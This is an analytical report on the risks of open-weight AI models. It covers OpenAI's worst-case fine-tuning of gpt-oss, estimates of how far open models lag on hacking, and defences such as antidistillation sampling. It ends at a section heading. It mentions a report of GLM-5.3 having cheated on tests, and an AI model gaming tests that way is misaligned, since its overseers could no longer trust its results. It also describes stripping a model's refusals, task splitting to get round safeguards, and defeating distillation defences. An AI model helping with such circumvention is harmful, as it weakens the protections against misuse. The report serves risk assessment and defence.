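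## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous other people could make the model by training it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with other models. The resulting models stayed below OpenAI's High threshold, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. But the tests barely covered training on a stronger model's outputs, so the result may not hold as stronger teacher models appear.

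### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refuses harmful requests, but Wallace and colleagues point out that a determined attacker will modify that version. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a similar model from scratch.

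OpenAI's assumed seven-figure budget is generous, since its upper end would pay for a training run as large as that of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models and the one OpenAI tested. That run took 2.1 million GPU-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and would cost about $4.2 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training. Someone with that much to spend would mainly lack the expertise and the money for failed attempts.

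The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (an updated DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and one restricted model, OpenAI's o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a restricted model or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts.

### Biology scores

The fully trained biology version of gpt-oss could search the web and had extra training on biology problems. OpenAI used four main tests. One is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up by working in a field. Another requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In the other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The procedures in TroubleshootingBench come from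 scientists' own work and are not available online.

| Test (scores in %) | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Web search and biology training added | Best other open model | o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 63 or 80, depending on the method |
| Long answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | about 20 |
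| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

Removing refusals made the largest difference, since the released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. Web search then accounted for most of the gain on tacit knowledge. The extra biology training added only 0.3 to 4.6 points to the scores of a model with web search and no refusals. An attacker could therefore probably get close to OpenAI's worst case for much less than a million dollars.

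The model remained weak at finding mistakes in procedures, even though OpenAI had added training data for this. On ProtocolQA, it scored 1.7 points higher than the released version, or about two questions out of 108, and 11 points lower than o3. It was almost level with o3 on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by a point on that test, but o3 is ahead in both OpenAI's model card and the scores above.

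SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web search. On SecureBio's virology questions, the fully trained version scored 36%, lower than the 42% scored by the version with only its refusals removed. With only 101 questions, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to test several versions instead of assuming that the most heavily trained one is the most dangerous.

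### Cybersecurity scores

Training gpt-oss for hacking improved its performance very little. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the trained model scored 3 points below o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

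Removing refusals and searching the web had helped in biology, but neither helped much with the cyber tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. The trained model did not try to search the web in 74% of its attempts, and searching helped it make progress in only 4%. It failed mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily, such as by spending too long on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early.

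An attacker can also try the same task many times. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here pass@$k$ is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and $p$ is its chance of success on a single attempt. The exponent $\alpha$ accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. It equals 1 if the attempts are independent and is smaller if they resemble each other. For example, if $p$ were 0.2, reaching a pass@$k$ of 75% would take 7 attempts when $\alpha$ is 1 and 39 when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

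The researchers estimated from the real data that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. They think this could be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computers. That many attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the models fine-tuned in the tests had not reached that level. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. OpenAI decided it would not, because at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most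 tests.

Outsiders can't fully check the first conclusion because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR also points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using, all except ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in procedures. The judgment that these models were below High may therefore have depended heavily on their weakness at that task.

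METR's review was useful but limited. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and adopted 9 of METR's 17. One of METR's requests led OpenAI to add training data on faulty procedures, which made the test harder to dismiss as too weak.

The second conclusion depended partly on timing. SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than R1, which was the strongest open model when SecureBio's assessment began. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with gpt-oss, so the estimated effect of releasing gpt-oss shrank.

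The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models and ran them without web search in its own tests. This probably underestimates how dangerous those models could become and overstates the advance gpt-oss made over them, so the comparison was cautious on this point.

### How risk can rise in small steps

A more basic problem with comparing each new model with existing open ones is that small increases can add up. Suppose developers may release any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model on some dangerous task. If the best open model scores 30%, ten releases could raise the best score to 60% without any of them breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

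OpenAI did apply an absolute limit by requiring gpt-oss to stay below High. This is the right remedy in principle, but it works across the industry only if other developers have limits too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly. It notes that one company can publish a model after minimal testing even if another would consider it too dangerous to release. That model becomes part of everyone else's baseline, so a careless developer can make later releases look safer.

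### What a stronger teacher could add

In biology, the researchers had o3 insert errors into existing laboratory procedures, then trained gpt-oss to find them. They report no training on o3's solutions or reasoning, so this work did not test whether gpt-oss could learn from a stronger model's answers.

The researchers briefly tried such training in cybersecurity. They had an internal forerunner of o3 attempt some of the training challenges, then fine-tuned gpt-oss on its successful attempts. They also tried a version in which gpt-oss first reworded the examples to bring them closer to its own style. Neither version improved gpt-oss's performance.

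That result suggests that a stronger model's outputs don't always help, but it is weak evidence about future teacher models. Even the finished o3 led the trained gpt-oss by only 3 points on the professional challenges, so gpt-oss may have had little to learn from o3's forerunner. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning methods similar to those it used for o3. A much stronger model, or one from another developer, might have skills that gpt-oss lacks.

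OpenAI also turned down an outside reviewer's suggestion that would have brought the test closer to task splitting. The reviewer recommended calculating the combined performance of restricted and open models, to see how far an open model could fill in where a restricted one refuses. OpenAI replied that its restricted models already answered nearly all the test questions, because most were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The exercise would therefore have revealed little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair objection to using those questions, but the test still did not measure the effect of combining models.

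OpenAI's finding therefore applies only to gpt-oss with the training methods and teachers OpenAI tried in 2025. With a better teacher, attackers could reach a higher score using the same published weights. In the chemistry study, the student gained nearly twice as much from Claude 4 Opus as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Suppose a later restricted model scores 70% on ProtocolQA, and training on its answers closes 38.8% of the gap between it and the fine-tuned gpt-oss, as in the main chemistry experiment. The fine-tuned model's score would rise from 28% to about 44%, just above the median expert's 42%. The 70% figure is invented, and the chemistry result may not carry over to biology. But the example shows how a model could pass a worst-case test comfortably at release and later come much closer to an expert baseline.

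OpenAI arguably had a better teacher available from the start. It had launched ChatGPT Agent the month before and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, but it used o3 as the restricted model for comparison. OpenAI also studied gpt-oss only as the model an attacker would improve, although other developers can use it as a teacher too.

### Judging a model by what others could extract

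In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose making worst-case testing a standard part of open releases. Writing on behalf of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), they argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They would also set lower thresholds for dangerous capabilities in open models, because the developers of these models cannot rely on filters or monitoring.

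Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build software around it;
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to those of a model developer.

A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that motivated attackers are a concern but says many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. This is less reassuring because users may not need that skill if someone else has already done the work. OpenAI's threat model did not cover every such case. METR notes that it excluded, for example, a biology start-up that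 retrains gpt-oss extensively and then releases the new weights.

The framework would still miss much of the risk from more capable teacher models. Fine-tuning can draw out abilities that the weights already support, but distillation from a teacher can also add new ones. Tse and colleagues list distillation and model merging among the changes that developers should consider, but mainly as ways to defeat safeguards. They recommend new tests when the developer changes its training data, methods, model design, tools or form of release, but not when another company releases a more capable model. They do tell developers to review periodically whether the general rise in capabilities should change their release thresholds. This could catch some of the risk, but only for future releases.

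Tse and colleagues also suggest lighter testing for models well below the restricted frontier, which could make the problem worse. Lighter testing makes sense if a model's abilities stay about the same after release, but the student in the chemistry study was well below its best teachers and gained a great deal from them. Light testing may be appropriate for a weak open model that would stay weak even after such training, but a developer can't establish that from the model's original scores.

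### How much skill and money to assume

The result of a worst-case test depends on what the developer means by a "well-resourced" attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project from Tsinghua University, recommends that developers describe the attacker before they begin testing. Zhang compares this to medical researchers registering their analysis plan before a trial. Describing the attacker first would make it harder to choose a convenient one after seeing the results, and easier to compare tests by different developers.

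The description would cover six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. OpenAI's study meets this standard fairly well, since it specifies the attacker's technical skill, training infrastructure, access to data and approximate budget. It gives much less detail on the group's size or how long the group could keep working.

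In capability transfer, waiting for a better teacher may help an attacker more than spending more money. The chemistry study used only 5,000 answers from its teacher, far fewer than a million-dollar project would require. An attacker who can wait a year may get a much better teacher for the same price. A test designed for a huge budget but only today's teachers could therefore underestimate what a patient attacker with little money could do. None of Zhang's six attributes specifically covers access to stronger models, although a developer could include it under infrastructure.

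Describing the attacker carefully doesn't prove that a model is safe. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In OpenAI's tests, a High score would have been strong evidence of danger, but a lower score leaves open the possibility that someone else will find better data or a better method.

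### Other developers' tests in 2026

Worst-case testing has not become routine since OpenAI's study. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, lists pre-release testing of how models respond to deliberate harmful retraining as a research priority.

The nonprofit SaferAI's evaluation of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was much narrower than OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, so refusals did not hide its abilities as they had hidden some of gpt-oss's. The cyber comparison with Claude is less certain because Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark on it. The article doesn't mention any further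 training of GLM-5.2, so the results are best read as a minimum for what attackers could achieve with the model.

Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but it released GLM-5.3 more cautiously. Tse and colleagues report that Zhipu first had selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives testers time to try training the model further, including on other models' outputs, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

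## The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag

When a restricted model gains a dangerous ability, its safeguards keep that ability from attackers only until an open-weight model can do the same. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models match the hacking abilities of restricted models four to seven months later. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare.

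### From test scores to months

AISI looks for an earlier restricted model that scored about as well as the open one, then counts the time between their releases:

$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{open}} - t_{\text{match}}$$

Here $t_{\text{open}}$ is the open model's release date and $t_{\text{match}}$ is the release date of the restricted model it matches. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI tested, came out in June 2026. On short tests it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from early February, which gives a lag of four months.

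The short tests were 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, but the hardest level had only eight tasks.

AISI also used longer simulated attacks, including The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack from the Kimi K3 evaluation. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so its lag on this test was just under seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

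Both ends of the "four to seven months" estimate come from the same open model on two kinds of test, so the range is not a margin of error. The difference between the two ends is roughly the ten weeks between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An open model that falls between two restricted ones has to be matched to one or the other, so the method can't measure the lag much more finely than the intervals between frontier releases.

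DeepSeek V4-Pro, the only other recent open model in the analysis, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models of its time, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on that test. AISI's range fairly describes the best open model in mid-2026, but not open models in general.

Measuring the lag in months avoids having to compare gaps on different scales, which complicated the K3 results. The lag depends only on which models perform about equally, so stretching the scoring scale doesn't change it.

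### How much more the open models could do

AISI says its setup probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it did not tailor its elicitation to them. Better prompts and tools may improve their results only slightly, but further training would probably improve them more. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Anthropic then tested both models on 100 tasks that involve taking control of a program. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them and GLM-5.2 on none.

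The base model behind GLM-5.2 could therefore support more hacking ability than AISI had measured a few weeks earlier. Few attackers could repeat Zhipu's training, but the well-resourced attackers in OpenAI's threat model for gpt-oss might be able to repeat part of it.

AISI also gave every model the same number of tokens, although their prices differ. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. A comparison at equal cost would probably show a shorter lag, although repeated attempts help less when a model keeps making the same mistakes.

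### Why Epoch AI's general estimate differs

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had lagged by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The general lag therefore seems to have grown slightly while the cyber lag shrank.

The two measures can differ partly because they cover different subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a developer could make its model much better at hacking without raising its index score much.

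Epoch also averages daily gaps, whereas AISI measures the lag once, from release to release. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and counts back to the last date on which the restricted frontier was not significantly better than that model. Its figure therefore grows with every day without a better open model, which should make its lag longer than AISI's.

Epoch's rule for a match, by contrast, makes the lag look shorter. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and an open model only has to beat the older model in 5% of them to count as having caught up. Epoch says that requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the lag from four months to six. The average gap in ability also suggests that four months is low, since it was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at the frontier's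 recent pace of 14 points a year.

Epoch's data for Kimi K2.6 show how much the estimated lag can depend on which closed model is used for comparison. K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, had scored 153.5. The lag is eight months if K2.6 is matched to GPT-5, which it had passed, and five months if it is matched to Gemini 3 Pro, which was slightly ahead.

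Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low for two further reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower an open model's scores. AISI also did not use the developers' own services for the open models, so poor hosting could have affected its results.

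Official estimates can also differ for the same model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's testers put V4-Pro eight months behind in overall ability. AISI put it five months behind on narrow cyber tasks.

### Estimates since July

Epoch published the main update on cybersecurity in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Barry and Lee used a cyber version of the index with 34 additional benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3 matched the restricted frontier of six to seven months earlier. The tests and the matching method both changed after AISI's analysis, so this result doesn't show that the lag has grown.

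The lag also varies between subjects and developers. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, puts open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

| Estimate | What the testers measured | Lag |
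|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking, earlier open models | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2), over 7 months (V4-Pro) |
| Epoch, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall ability of V4-Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
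| Epoch, October 2026 | Hacking, 34 added benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores of two new open models | 93 days and 177 days |

Longer attacks still seem to separate the models more than shorter ones. In November, the testing company Vals ran a DeepSeek model and a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, through two simulated break-ins. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on the test, gives overall scores of 73% for the DeepSeek model and 81% for the OpenAI model. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model completed 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model completed 27.

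Events in October also led Nathan Lambert to revisit his earlier position. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published by Interconnects in April, had argued that open models kept up well on benchmarks but could not yet match restricted ones as dependable agents. Even then, Lambert found the prospect of an open model as capable as Claude Mythos harder to dismiss than earlier scares, because the threat to computer systems was no longer hypothetical.

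Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", as the point when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He also thinks the strain on responders looks like the system working. The disclosures alone are weak evidence about open models, since defenders also use restricted models to find flaws. Epoch gave a more direct warning the day before Lambert's article, reporting that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

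### Forecasting an open equivalent

An evaluator can add the lag to the date on which a restricted model first crosses a capability threshold. If the shortest and longest plausible lags are $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$, the open equivalent should arrive in this window:

$$t_{\text{threshold}} + L_{\min} \;\le\; t_{\text{open}} \;\le\; t_{\text{threshold}} + L_{\max}$$

Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April 2026, can be used to test this method. AISI said the model's advance in hacking was among the largest it had seen, and warned that the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat it. Applying the lag anyway would have predicted an open equivalent between August and November.

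GLM-5.3 came out in August, at the early end of the forecast window. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the forecast was right on this benchmark.

Other tests are less clear. If Epoch's six to seven months run from GLM-5.3's release, the model had only reached the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, instead count back from October, which would mean it had reached the frontier of March or April. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attack scenarios. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this followed a progression Irregular had first seen in restricted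 models with GPT-5.2, eight months earlier. GLM-5.3 probably caught up with Mythos Preview at attacking one well-known piece of software before it did at hacking in general.

A current example is Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run with their safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra was publicly known by 23 October 2026, when Mantell and Stewart listed it at the top of Epoch's index. If a developer had made taking control of this network its threshold, a lag of four to seven months from that date would mean an open-weight model reaching it between 23 February and 23 May 2027. Both dates should be somewhat earlier if GPT-6 Astra came out well before 23 October.

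The later date is the better central guess, because Zero Energy is a long attack and open models have lagged further behind on those. But defenders should probably plan for February, since preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. The true window is wider than three months. AISI based its range on two open models, and using the longest lag from its 2025 tests would move the end of the window to 23 August.

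The forecast also assumes that somebody will publish such a model. Developers may keep their strongest models private, or delay releasing the weights, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. The evaluator should measure the lag up to the day the weights are released, because until then the developer can still monitor users and withdraw access.

### Separating distillation from other causes

The lag is useful for forecasting how abilities spread, but not for explaining why. A developer of open-weight models may catch up by training on a restricted model's outputs, doing its own research, buying more chips or using published methods. Any of these would shorten the lag, so its drop from 6–10 months to 4–7 months isn't evidence that distillation increased.

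A developer can also match a model without learning from it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of large US firms and barred Chinese ones, according to a post that Mediafax reproduces. Zhipu therefore probably had little or no access to the model's outputs, yet its GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench four months later. Anthropic says Zhipu collected hacking solutions from another US developer's model, so distillation may still have helped.

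Zhipu kept the same base model for GLM-5.3, so new pre-training can't explain its improvement over GLM-5.2. But post-training can include both distilled examples and reinforcement learning, and Zhipu's statement doesn't distinguish between them.

Differences in lag between subjects are only weak evidence that refusals keep hacking skills out of distilled models, as some suggested for K3. Epoch's estimates seem consistent with that explanation, since they put open models six to seven months behind in hacking and four months behind in general ability. However, the general lag rises to six months under the stricter matching rule, and open models are also about seven months behind on furniture assembly, which no safeguard blocks. Some subjects may be harder to catch up in than others.

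Isolating distillation's effect on the lag would require the same kind of paired training runs as measuring the Chinese developers' gains, with equal computing power, reinforcement learning and numbers of examples. One copy of the model would learn from a restricted model's answers and the other from an open model's answers to the same questions. The developer could then find the earlier restricted model that each copy matches in capability. In a hypothetical example, if the first copy were four months behind and the second seven, access to the restricted teacher would have shortened the lag by three months. Nobody has published such a comparison for a leading open model.

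Even this experiment could miss some distillation, because the open teacher may have learned from restricted models. A third copy, trained on its own answers as in the chemistry study, would show how much any outside teacher adds.

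## Antidistillation sampling and other ways to make outputs less useful for training

A developer can't control what customers do with a restricted model's text, but it can try to make that text less useful for training another model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed doing this by changing which words the model chooses. In tests, the method could wipe out the student model's gains in maths, but only at a setting where the teacher model got about 30% of the questions wrong. Companies mostly rely on simpler measures, such as hiding the model's reasoning and checking who their customers are. There is little public evidence of how much dangerous ability any of these measures prevents a student model from gaining.

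### How the method chooses words

A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence. Antidistillation sampling favours the ones that would most harm a model trained on them. The developer doesn't know which model somebody else will train on its outputs, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in.

The developer first measures the stand-in's loss, $\ell(\theta_P)$, on the ability the developer wants to protect. $\theta_P$ is the stand-in's weights, and a higher loss means worse performance. The gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$ points in the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in that direction produces a slightly worse copy of the stand-in.

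Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the developer compares the two copies' predictions and gives every candidate token a score:

$$\hat{\Delta}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

The prompt and the text so far are $x_{1:t}$, and $x_{t+1}$ is the candidate. The score is positive if the worse copy is more likely to write the token than the original is. The teacher then picks its next token with these probabilities:

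$$\tilde{p}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_T) + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\right)$$

The teacher's weights are $\theta_T$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $Z$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary sampling.

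It may not be obvious why words that a worse model prefers should harm a student. Training on a token moves the student's weights in the direction that makes the token more likely. For a very small step, the stand-in's loss changes in proportion to

$$\left\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_P)\right\rangle$$

This inner product is positive when the two directions broadly agree. It measures how much more likely the token becomes when the weights move along $g$, which is what $\hat{\Delta}$ estimates, so the developer needs only two runs of the stand-in per token instead of a trial training step for every word in the vocabulary.

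In this invented example, the temperature is 1 and the teacher is about to start a new sentence in a maths solution.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ | New probability | New probability with $\lambda$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Thus | 0.38 | +0.5 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| fiber | 0.02 | +1.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The main effect is to swap one sensible word for another. But a nonsense word also becomes more likely, and a trace has hundreds of places where one could appear.

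The method relies on the teacher's confidence in the tokens that matter to keep answers correct, because the sampling rule doesn't check the final answer. If the teacher gives the correct digit a probability of 99.9%, a modest score for a wrong digit hardly changes that probability. A larger $\lambda$ can outweigh even that confidence, and then the teacher makes mistakes.

### What the student and the teacher lose

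Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled 7B model as the teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the stand-in and a 3B Llama model as the student. They tested maths on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark. For comparison, they degraded the teacher's text by raising its sampling temperature.

The higher temperature pushed the student below its score before training only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did the same with the teacher's accuracy at 70%. For milder settings, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of roughly 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher.

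That is much better than adding randomness, but it is still a bad tradeoff for a company that sells its model's answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, think that even a 10% relative drop in the teacher's performance would probably rule out commercial use.

Accuracy also understates the damage, because a benchmark that checks only the final answer would count a garbled response as a success if that answer is right. In one published example, from a setting where the teacher scored 70.8%, the trace opens with the word "fiber" repeated and a statement that the model's main role is to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call each other). It then correctly solves a problem about selling paintings. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar pattern,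 including traces that switch language in the middle of an English question.

The defence also works only if text that harms the stand-in harms the real student too. This held in the original test, even though the stand-in came from Alibaba and the student from Meta. But both models had about 3 billion parameters, and a company might train a student hundreds of times larger. The score also describes only one tiny training step from the stand-in's original weights, while a real student takes many steps and its weights change far more. When *The Distillation Game* (2026) replaced the stand-in with a smaller one, the defence's strength had to be reset to restore the teacher's accuracy.

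*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) points out that most tests also assume people will train on the text exactly as they receive it. *The Distillation Game* found that antidistillation sampling protects considerably less against someone who adapts to it. Libon and colleagues show that changing the assumed attacker can reverse the conclusion about the method. They warn that a defence with an unstated threat model can give companies and regulators false assurance.

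### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Hiding the reasoning trace is a simpler defense. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation calls these traces a prime target and says developers typically obscure them. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries instead. The brief does not estimate how much protection hiding the traces provides.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences by applying each one to a 14B Qwen model's answers to 10,000 prompts, then training a 7B Qwen model on the results. Only removing the reasoning from the answers made a large difference. It cut the 7B model's score on MATH-500 from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not lower its coding score, because a finished program already reflects most of the reasoning that went into it.

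In Jiang's version, the student saw only the final result, such as "42" for a maths problem. A commercial model that hides its trace usually still explains its answer, so the drop to 31.4% probably overstates the protection from hiding the trace.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a 3B Llama student scored 57.7% on GSM8K after training on the teacher's normal traces, 8.6% after training on traces rewritten to be hard to learn from, and 5.2% after training on final answers alone. Rewriting did not lower the teacher's accuracy, which makes it look more practical than antidistillation sampling. However, *The Distillation Game* warns against judging such methods by the teacher's and student's accuracy alone.

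Anthropic provides the most relevant evidence because it tested dangerous abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's document, describes two defences. One summarises the model's reasoning, and the other uses a small model to shorten the remarks Claude writes between tool calls, since those also reveal how it works. Anthropic fine-tuned base models on real transcripts to see what they would learn. The defences clearly reduced the gains in agentic coding and cyberattack tests, but the results in biology were mixed.

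This is the right kind of test, although a defence that clearly reduces the student's gain can still leave a large one. Anthropic itself describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. In tests on maths, Javaheri and colleagues found that a defence can look effective immediately after distillation but stop working once the student trains further.

### Checking customers and altering suspicious answers

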